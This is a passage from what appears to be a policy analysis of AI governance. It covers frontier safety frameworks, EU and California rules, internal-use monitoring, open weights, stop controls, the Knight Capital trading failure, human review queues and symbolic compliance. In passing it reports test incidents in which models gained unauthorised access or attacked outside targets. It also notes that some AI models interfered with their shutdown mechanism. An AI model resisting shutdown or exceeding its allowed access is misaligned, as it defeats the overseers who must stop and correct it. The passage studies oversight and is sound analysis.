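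A company's best-known framework may also not be the one the law enforces. Anthropic addresses SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents, because its own policy defines "catastrophic risk" differently. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework* separate from its Preparedness Framework. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping or dropping a promise in the better-known document therefore may not affect a company's legal duties.

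In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice for such models. The chapter also relies on a framework that each provider writes. Under Commitment 8, the framework must state who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment, explains that providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

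The requirement for resources is the more valuable part, since naming four responsible people takes little effort. But a well-funded risk team can still accept a risk that the public would reject, and Commitment 8 covers who makes that judgement without specifying what it should be. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results and the amount of computation used.

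### Use inside the company

Release tiers offer no protection from a model before its release. Staff and internal agents use new models first, often with fewer filters and with access to the company's own code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some staff used a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring that follows a whole series of actions.

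The frameworks treat this stage unevenly. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, its safeguards also cover high-risk internal uses. Exempting internal use from the misuse safeguards makes sense if the danger comes from malicious customers, but less so for cyberattacks, because the July breach happened without a malicious user.

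Anthropic's thresholds give more weight to internal use. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside an AI company could influence how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its staff could use the model both before the determination and during those 30 days. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment, monitoring that examines records afterwards, and controls that block actions as they happen.

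Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

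If a quarter of a model's serious incidents occur before release, even perfect safeguards that begin at release can prevent only the other three quarters. Nobody knows the real share, but the incidents of summer 2026 all occurred in tests. A pause on general release has the same limit, because it does not by itself stop a company's staff from using the model.

### Published weights

Access conditions depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Once it publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. Google DeepMind notes that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguard built into the model or deployed with it. The developer can no longer see who uses the model, refuse a customer or correct a mistake in a filter. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so the frameworks tie levels to security as well as filtering.

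Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the developer has to assess the model correctly before release. Suppose a company rates a model as harmless in January, and researchers discover in June that better tools let it write working attacks on power stations. If the company hosts the model, it can move it to a restricted tier that day. If it has published the weights, it can warn people, but the copies will keep working. The level assigned to an open model therefore has to allow for every improvement that others might make later, which evaluators cannot test in advance.

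Google DeepMind's framework still permits publication if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Publication lets outside researchers study a model closely, and users do not have to depend on one company. But all three frameworks allow competitors' releases to influence a company's own safeguards, so an open model without filters could lower the standard that other companies apply to models they still control.

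### Identity checks

Restricted tiers usually depend on finding out who the user is. Google DeepMind lists user verification among its possible safeguards, and Anthropic lifts some filters for users it trusts. Developers want this option in fields such as cybersecurity, where a defender looking for flaws in a hospital's network and a criminal who intends to exploit them may send the same request. A filter based only on the request will either obstruct the defender or help the criminal.

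An identity check supplies some of the missing information. It can establish that a user works for a security company, but not what the user will do next month, or whether someone has stolen the account. The restricted tier also attracts attackers, because it has fewer filters. These invented figures show how a small tier can matter:

| | Public tier | Trusted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 5,000 |
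| Accounts that someone uses to attempt an attack | 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 | 1 in 1,000, or 5 |
| Attempts that the filters stop | 99% | None |
| Attempts that get the model's help | 10 | 5 |

The trusted tier has one user for every 2,000 in the public tier, but it contributes half as many successful attempts as the public tier. Monitoring would reduce its successful attempts, and so would the fear of being caught, because investigators can trace verified users by name. Both depend on what happens after the identity check, so a rule that required only verification would leave out much of the protection.

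Release tiers with few users may also receive less testing. Google DeepMind can skip its full capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. This is reasonable for ten testers under contract, but the small number of users is not evidence about what the model can do.

### What restricted access can achieve

Despite these limits, a developer that hosts its own model has options it would lose by publishing the weights. The evidence for three of the main benefits of hosting varies in quality.

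Developers can withdraw access to their models. OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to the long-task model and later restored part of it. After the Hugging Face breach, it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Both cases involved the company's own systems, so they do not show how quickly a company would withdraw a model from millions of paying customers, which would be just as easy technically but far more expensive.

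Logs have also proved useful, though mostly after the event. Anthropic could find its incidents of unauthorised access in old test records only because outsiders had not been running the model on their own machines. But it found one of them seven months after it happened, and a log helps limit harm only if a person or monitoring system reads it in time. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, but its account of the new system doesn't include a detection rate, so readers can't tell how often the monitoring would miss such activity and trigger no alert.

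The third benefit is that defenders who get a capable model before attackers do have time to find and repair flaws first. This is the main argument for restricted releases of models that are good at hacking, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. How much the head start helps depends on how soon a comparable model becomes generally available and how quickly defenders can act. If a comparable model is generally available after six months, a software company that repairs a flaw in one month benefits greatly, but a hospital that needs eight months to install the repair is still exposed when attackers get the model. By then, attackers may also be able to use the published repair to locate the flaw. A developer controls only its own release date, so the head start ends as soon as any competitor offers the same ability more widely.

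Measuring this benefit would require counting the flaws defenders had repaired by the time comparable models reached the public, and estimating how many they would have repaired anyway. Counting the flaws a model finds is easier, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it.

### The European Commission's questions

The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the summer's incidents were its first occasion to examine these commitments. By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The Commission's AI Office sent them after judging the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient,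 according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In November, the Commission asked for more information, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are better than asking whether a framework exists. The question about monitoring is particularly useful because a framework that relies on monitoring could stay the same while the monitoring becomes less effective.

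By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and legal experts have questioned whether it applies to models that were still being tested. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the sceptics are right, the EU's rules would largely leave internal testing to the developers' own frameworks, even though these models did their harm during internal testing. Under the Commission's view, a provider would have to answer for how it contains a model even before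 assigning it to a public tier.

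## Stop buttons and automatic limits

Filters, sandboxes and access controls are meant to prevent a system from starting something harmful. If they fail, someone has to stop the system, and several rules require developers to make that possible. But a way to stop a system helps only if someone uses it before most of the harm has happened.

### Duties to make stopping possible

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An abrupt halt can itself do harm, for instance if a surgical robot loses power with an instrument inside the patient, so the provider has to work out in advance what a safe halt would be. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt.

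California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, went further for the largest models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train, as well as some large modifications of them. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The bill also contained these provisions:

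- The developer had to describe in detail, in a written protocol, the conditions under which it would shut a model down.
- When shutting a model down, it had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run such models.

The bill did not define "promptly", but it required developers to set the conditions for a shutdown in advance. Unlike Article 14, it therefore addressed the decision to stop as well as the means of stopping.

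The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in a Fortune commentary that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source software because developers would hesitate to build on a program they feared someone might delete. The law professor Mark Lemley added in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company that publishes its code can't track what others change, so it can't ensure that an off switch still works.

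Another AI researcher, Bengio (2024), replied in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. The bill's text supports this reply, since no developer would have had to delete a copy on someone else's computer. But this also meant that the duty did nothing about those copies, so SB 1047 relied on a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

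The state's chamber of commerce called the duty on computing clusters unreasonable (CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*). A switch at the cluster would have worked even if the developer refused to act. But the cluster's operator would usually know less than the developer about what a model was doing and who depended on it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention the shutdown duty.

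SB 53, which California enacted a year later, left out the shutdown duty, as the law firm ZwillGen notes in *Artificial Intelligence*. It kept duties to plan for incidents and report them. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown procedure, but a developer that includes one in its framework must follow it.

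### Time to notice, decide and act

A stop control prevents a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

where the time to harm runs from the start of the fault until the damage has happened. In the formula for remaining harm, this condition determines a, the share of detected errors that someone can act on in time. A stop button shortens only the time to act, which is often the smallest part. When the UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked outside targets in July, staff ended the tests within an hour of the alert, but the attacks had begun three days earlier. A faster button would have saved less than an hour.

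A late stop still prevents further harm when the harm builds up gradually. But when an agent can do all the damage in a single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, a check has to come before the action.

Stopping also means different things for different systems. A chatbot stops producing text and nothing else continues, though users keep what they have already read. An agent may be halfway through a task, such as moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deleting the originals as it goes. Halting it then leaves 5,000 records in each database, and perhaps neither is usable. A safe halt would require finishing the move or undoing it. Halting the agent also doesn't reverse payments it has already sent, and a program it started on another server may keep running.

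*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, groups checks by what they can still prevent. A monitor that runs during an action can interrupt it, for instance when its cost exceeds a budget, but a check that runs afterwards can prevent only the next action.

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people hold, so a duty to stop the model would have to apply to whoever runs each copy. The model must also be unable to tamper with the stop control, because in some tests AI models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down.

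### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in ordinary trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

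Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight was updating it for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the setting that used to switch Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

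When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began using Power Peg to process customers' orders. It kept sending small orders to the exchanges without registering that it had already filled those customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

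From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, but the account holding them collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these had come from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The code was a natural suspect because it was the newest change, but removing it activated Power Peg on those servers too.

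Knight could have stopped the losses without finding the fault. It lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if staff had been told to disconnect the router whenever a large position remained unexplained for five minutes. The actual figure might have differed, because the SEC gives no minute-by-minute losses and the failed repair made matters worse. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted customers' business, which may be why staff tried to repair the system first. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

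### What Knight's limits missed

Knight did not rely on human attention alone. It had several limits, some of them automatic, but none could stop these orders:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The customers' orders were valid, and the router created the faulty ones afterwards |
| A price cap 9.5% from the best market price | It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, including the 212 |
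| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | Nothing connected the limit to the system that sent orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown after set losses | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in the first second, and a connected limit would have stopped the router almost at once. The checks on incoming orders failed Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, because the orders that reached the exchanges did not pass through them.

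### Limits that act without a person

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required automatic limits for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

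Knight had assessed its own compliance before the rule took effect. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so their review could miss a limit that worked but was in the wrong place.

The SEC's rule on risk management controls ties the type of control to the speed of the system. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual checks if a broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the pre-trade checks must be automated. Article 14 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, although an AI agent can also act faster than a person can check.

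The broker must be ready to show how each threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, but it chooses the thresholds itself and could set them too high to have any effect. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms had unreasonable thresholds. Some firms exclude certain types of order from their price checks, a gap similar to the one in Knight's price cap. FINRA recommends testing whether a block triggers when an order crosses the limit.

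Exchanges have automatic limits too. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock after a sharp price move, and a newer mechanism, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a price band. SEC staff describe these as ways to limit the impact of errors, whereas the Market Access Rule is meant to keep errors out of the market. An exchange's price limits can't replace a broker's own limits, because they respond to a stock's price, not to how much one firm has bought. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A firm can build up a ruinous position across many other stocks without moving any of their prices that far.

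### When no reviewer answers in time

Some automatic limits hold an action for a person to approve or reject, instead of rejecting it automatically. The designer then has to choose what happens if nobody answers.

In Besanson's main example, an agent buys supplies for a company. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager to approve, change or refuse it. If the manager does not decide within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. The company sets both figures. The time limit should be no longer than what Besanson calls the reversibility window, the period in which someone can still undo the action without extra cost.

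How often the time runs out depends on the number of reviewers and their workload. For a single reviewer, Besanson's queueing model gives

average wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of orders arriving per hour, μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, and ρ is λ/μ. The model assumes that orders arrive at random and that some take longer to review than others. A manager who needs five minutes per order on average can handle 12 an hour:

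| Orders per hour | Average wait with no time limit | Share that run out of time with a 10-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes | 10% |
| 9 | 15 minutes | 17% |
| 11 | 55 minutes | 22% |

Orders that reach the time limit leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest. The last column allows for this, and counts an order as answered once the manager starts to review it. Even when orders arrive at half the rate the manager can handle, one in ten runs out of time. If orders arrived at nine an hour and the system allowed those left unanswered, about 17% would go through with no review, yet the company could truthfully say that it sends every large order to a manager. Anyone who wanted a bad order to go through could also submit many others at the same time. Besanson therefore argues that allowing orders by default makes the review useless when the workload is high.

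Refusing by default removes this risk, but at nine orders an hour it would reject about 17% of them, and most of those rejected are probably legitimate. The company could hire another reviewer, send fewer orders for review, or block some kinds of order completely. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts also makes stopping the default.

Besanson tested the design only in a simulation with synthetic data. When its checks were exact, the design let through no forbidden orders, but that result follows almost automatically from how it was built. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, some violations got through, and their number depended on how often the checks failed. Besanson also presents refusal by default as a way to satisfy Article 14, but the article doesn't cover what should happen when an overseer is absent.

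Refusal isn't always the safer choice when nobody answers. A late purchase is usually a nuisance, but a system that controls a patient's ventilator must default to a setting that keeps the patient alive until someone arrives.

### The cost of automatic limits

An automatic limit can cap the damage even if no one notices a problem. If a hospital's purchasing agent can spend at most €100,000 a day, a faulty agent can't waste more than that in a day. The cap has to apply to the daily total, because an agent could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000 and stay below a limit on single orders. The Market Access Rule likewise covers both individual orders and a firm's total exposure.

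The limit also blocks harmless actions. If a flood destroys the hospital's storeroom and the hospital needs €250,000 of supplies that day, the cap stops the agent from buying them. A permanent cap of €300,000 would allow the purchase, but would triple the most that a faulty agent could waste on any other day. For rules that nobody may break, Besanson accepts more wrongly blocked actions and sends them to a person, which adds to the queue.

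FINRA distinguishes "hard" blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from "soft" blocks, which staff can release after a review. It advises firms to record why they released an order and to have a supervisor check the reasons. When a firm raises a limit temporarily, it should have a process for restoring the original value. Otherwise, a hospital that raises a limit to €300,000 during a flood could still have that limit in place months later.

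An automatic limit also has to apply to something measurable, such as money spent, messages sent or files deleted. A recruitment tool can unfairly rank women below men while staying within any limit on spending or speed.

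## How compliance is checked

An unfair hiring tool can stay within every automatic limit, so its safeguards protect applicants only if someone finds out whether those safeguards work. Under most AI rules, either the company checks its own compliance or an outsider reads the company's documentation. How much weight a pass deserves depends on what the checker examined.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors assess both the design and the operation of a control. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch the errors it is meant for when competent people carry it out as written. The operation is effective if people carried it out that way over a period. American accountants report on service companies' controls in SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report covers design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation, usually over several months.

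Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed in design because it wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. A rule that two recruiters must read every rejected application might be well designed but still fail in operation if the second recruiter stops reading them.

To test whether a control is operating, auditors ask staff about it, watch them work, inspect records or repeat the work themselves. The choice of method matters a great deal for human review. Suppose an auditor picks 25 of Cigna's PxDx denials at random and inspects the records. The auditor would find a doctor's signature on all 25, even if some of the denials were wrong. Repeating the work could expose those mistakes, because the auditor would open the patients' files and decide whether each denial was right.

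Sample size matters too. If a procedure fails in a share f of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all pass is

(1 − f)^n

A system that fails 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 25 tests in a row. So 25 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in ten.

AI rules differ in how far they test either quality:

| Regime | Who checks | Design | Operation |
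|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for a hiring system | The provider, before sale | Yes | Limited, mostly through the provider's own monitoring after sale |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The provider, then the Commission | Yes, through the provider's framework | Mainly when the Commission demands information |
| California's SB 53 | The state, if it investigates | Little, because developers write their own frameworks | Developers must follow their frameworks, but no outside auditor routinely checks |
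| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | A certification body | Yes | Yes, but only for management procedures |

New York City's Local Law 144 fits neither column, because its auditors measure a hiring tool's results and don't examine any control.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a company wants to start selling software that ranks job applicants in the EU in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. Under Annex VI of the AI Act, it carries out the conformity assessment itself, in three steps:

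1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system consists of the company's procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.
3. It verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

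The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the product. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it, but no outside body has to see it before the product goes on sale.

The documentation has to include the results of tests on the software, so the company needs some evidence about how well the tool ranks people. The documentation also has to assess which oversight measures the tool needs, but here the company could describe an override button and a training module without counting the errors that recruiters miss. Even a conscientious company would find it hard to test how well oversight works in practice, because the oversight takes place in its customers' offices. After the sale, the company depends on those customers for information, and an employer has little reason to report that its recruiters accept every ranking.

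There are sensible reasons for self-assessment. The provider knows the product best, outside assessors with the right expertise are scarce, and EU law has long let manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves. Authorities can fine the provider for breaking the rules and demand its documentation and, under some conditions, its source code. But the first independent check may come only after someone complains, and an applicant whose application no recruiter saw may not know there is anything to complain about.

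### Standards for management and for oversight

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its request for the standards. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong.

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

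EN 18286 helps the hiring company with the first step of Annex VI, because it offers a framework for governance, documentation and control over the product's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything", but the standard doesn't give the company a presumption that recruiters can oversee the tool effectively. A company could have excellent procedures for recording and discussing errors and still sell a tool whose errors recruiters rarely catch.

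The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists several topics that Article 14 leaves open:

- Providers would have to deal with testing for automation bias as well as the awareness that the Act already requires.
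- A clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where people can't intervene in real time address systems that act faster than their overseers.
- A clause on overload addresses a problem for which the Act sets no limit on caseloads.
- For remote biometric identification, the draft covers ways to keep reviewers independent.

The wording of these clauses will determine how much they would constrain a hiring tool. A clause on testing could require the provider to measure a detection rate and reach a minimum, which would supply the figure that Article 14 lacks. It could also accept any documented test, whatever the result, and so require only another report from the company. Either way, the standard will be voluntary, and a provider that doesn't follow it can try to show compliance by other means.

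### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes these clauses. The European Commission (2025) confirmed to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee's minutes and lists of participants go only to the experts taking part, not to the public.

The group took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. It wanted experts to disclose their affiliations, consultants to name their clients, and the committee to publish its minutes and working documents.

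It matters who the drafters are because they may have to pay to comply with what they write. A software company whose employee helps draft the clause on automation bias has an interest in cheap tests, but that employee may also know better than most which tests are practical. Disclosure would let outsiders consider both facts without excluding anyone from the drafting, although some experts might speak less frankly if minutes are published.

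The European Commission pointed to its own checks in its reply to the inquiry. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts but don't vote or draft, and the Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content. It can refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, in which case following the standard would give no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and member states can still object after citation.

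The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the point in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards but had not decided whether the same applies to papers from the drafting process. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she asked the Commission to use its means to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested how. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

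### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants outside confirmation of its practices can already seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certification body reads the company's documents, checks whether staff follow them, and returns for audits in later years.

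The certificate therefore rests on some evidence from practice, but only about how the company manages its AI system. An auditor might confirm that the hiring company assesses the risk of unfair rankings, makes someone responsible for it and reviews the results each year. The auditor doesn't have to test the system on 1,000 CVs and count the mistakes, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. If the company finds a high error rate and accepts it through the proper procedure, it may keep its certificate.

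Such a certificate still has some value, because a company that never looks for unfair rankings is unlikely to correct them. But a customer would be wrong to read it as a statement about how the software behaves, and it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard behind the certificate did not fully align with the Act.

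### Symbolic compliance

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, offers an explanation of why companies invest in visible safeguards. It examines how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws that were weakly enforced and did not define discrimination precisely. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which signaled that they took the law seriously whether or not hiring became fairer.

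In Edelman's account, these structures can eventually change what the law means. She and her colleagues analysed US federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from an employer's structures that it had treated people fairly, without asking whether the structures worked. This was especially likely when a case depended on features of the organisation that judges couldn't observe directly. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates shape its content.

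A judge also can't easily observe how attentively a person reviews AI outputs. The AI Act goes further than the process Edelman described in one respect, because the presumption of conformity makes deference to an accepted practice part of the law from the start. The Commission is supposed to keep that practice from being empty by reviewing each standard, so a great deal depends on whether it examines the content under the headings.

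In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, from company accounts to hospitals and universities. He argued that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own control systems instead of its work, and that the resulting reports could become rituals that reassured people but gave them little information. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its work, as when a compliance team writes oversight reports that no recruiter reads. The audit may also change the work. If recruiters have to write a page of justification whenever they override an AI system's recommendation but nothing when they accept it, the records will look thorough and the recruiters will override less often.

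### Checklists, audit washing and humanwashing

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design an AI fairness checklist. The practitioners saw a risk that teams would tick the boxes without thinking, but they also thought a checklist could give an employee who was worried about fairness a formal reason to raise it. Which of these happens depends largely on whether managers allow time for the work and act on the answers.

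In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) called the external version of the problem "audit-washing" and warned that poorly defined audits could make a harmful system look acceptable. For example, an auditor might honestly report that a hiring tool passed its tests, while the employer's publicity omits that the tests covered gender but not age or disability.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to describing human review as having a "human in the loop", a phrase they trace to engineering. A robot's remote operator is part of a loop because they receive information from its sensors and send commands back. A recruiter who receives a ranking is not in a comparable loop. The phrase also confuses directing what happens, as a person in a control loop does, with receiving information, as a colleague kept "in the loop" does.

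Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who meets the phrase ask whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, they suggest asking what effect this has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. They consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if the person has no evident effect.

These questions are useful for a buyer or a journalist, but missing evidence doesn't prove that a reviewer is useless, because the organisation may never have measured the reviewer's effect. A visible effect doesn't prove that a reviewer protects people either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often overruled a discriminatory AI but still reproduced its bias. *Humanwashing* makes an argument about language and has no new measurements of how often companies make empty claims. It proposes surveys and workplace observation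 to find out.

### Evidence that formal duties change conduct

Early evidence on the AI Act gives some support to the theory of symbolic compliance, under which formal duties can produce paperwork and little else. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. It identifies responses to the Act that include "vague compliance", "calculated non-compliance" and positioning products to reduce regulatory exposure. But participants also described learning, building expertise and fitting the new rules into existing processes. The interviews took place in September and October 2025, long before the high-risk duties applied, so they are better evidence of expectations than of conduct. Companies that want simpler rules also have a reason to emphasise the burden.

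Older fields provide better tests. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity measures led to more women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity performance had little effect. Employers made the broadest gains when they made particular people responsible for results, for instance through dedicated staff or a committee, and other measures also worked better in those workplaces. The employers chose their own measures, so some of the difference may reflect greater commitment, but the results suggest that an office can affect outcomes when someone in it is responsible for results.

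Planning duties can work too. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that American factories reduced their toxic releases more in states that required them to plan such reductions than in states that did not. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which firms carry out plans that pay for themselves, because a factory that wastes fewer chemicals often saves money. But the factories reported their own releases, so part of the reduction could reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution.

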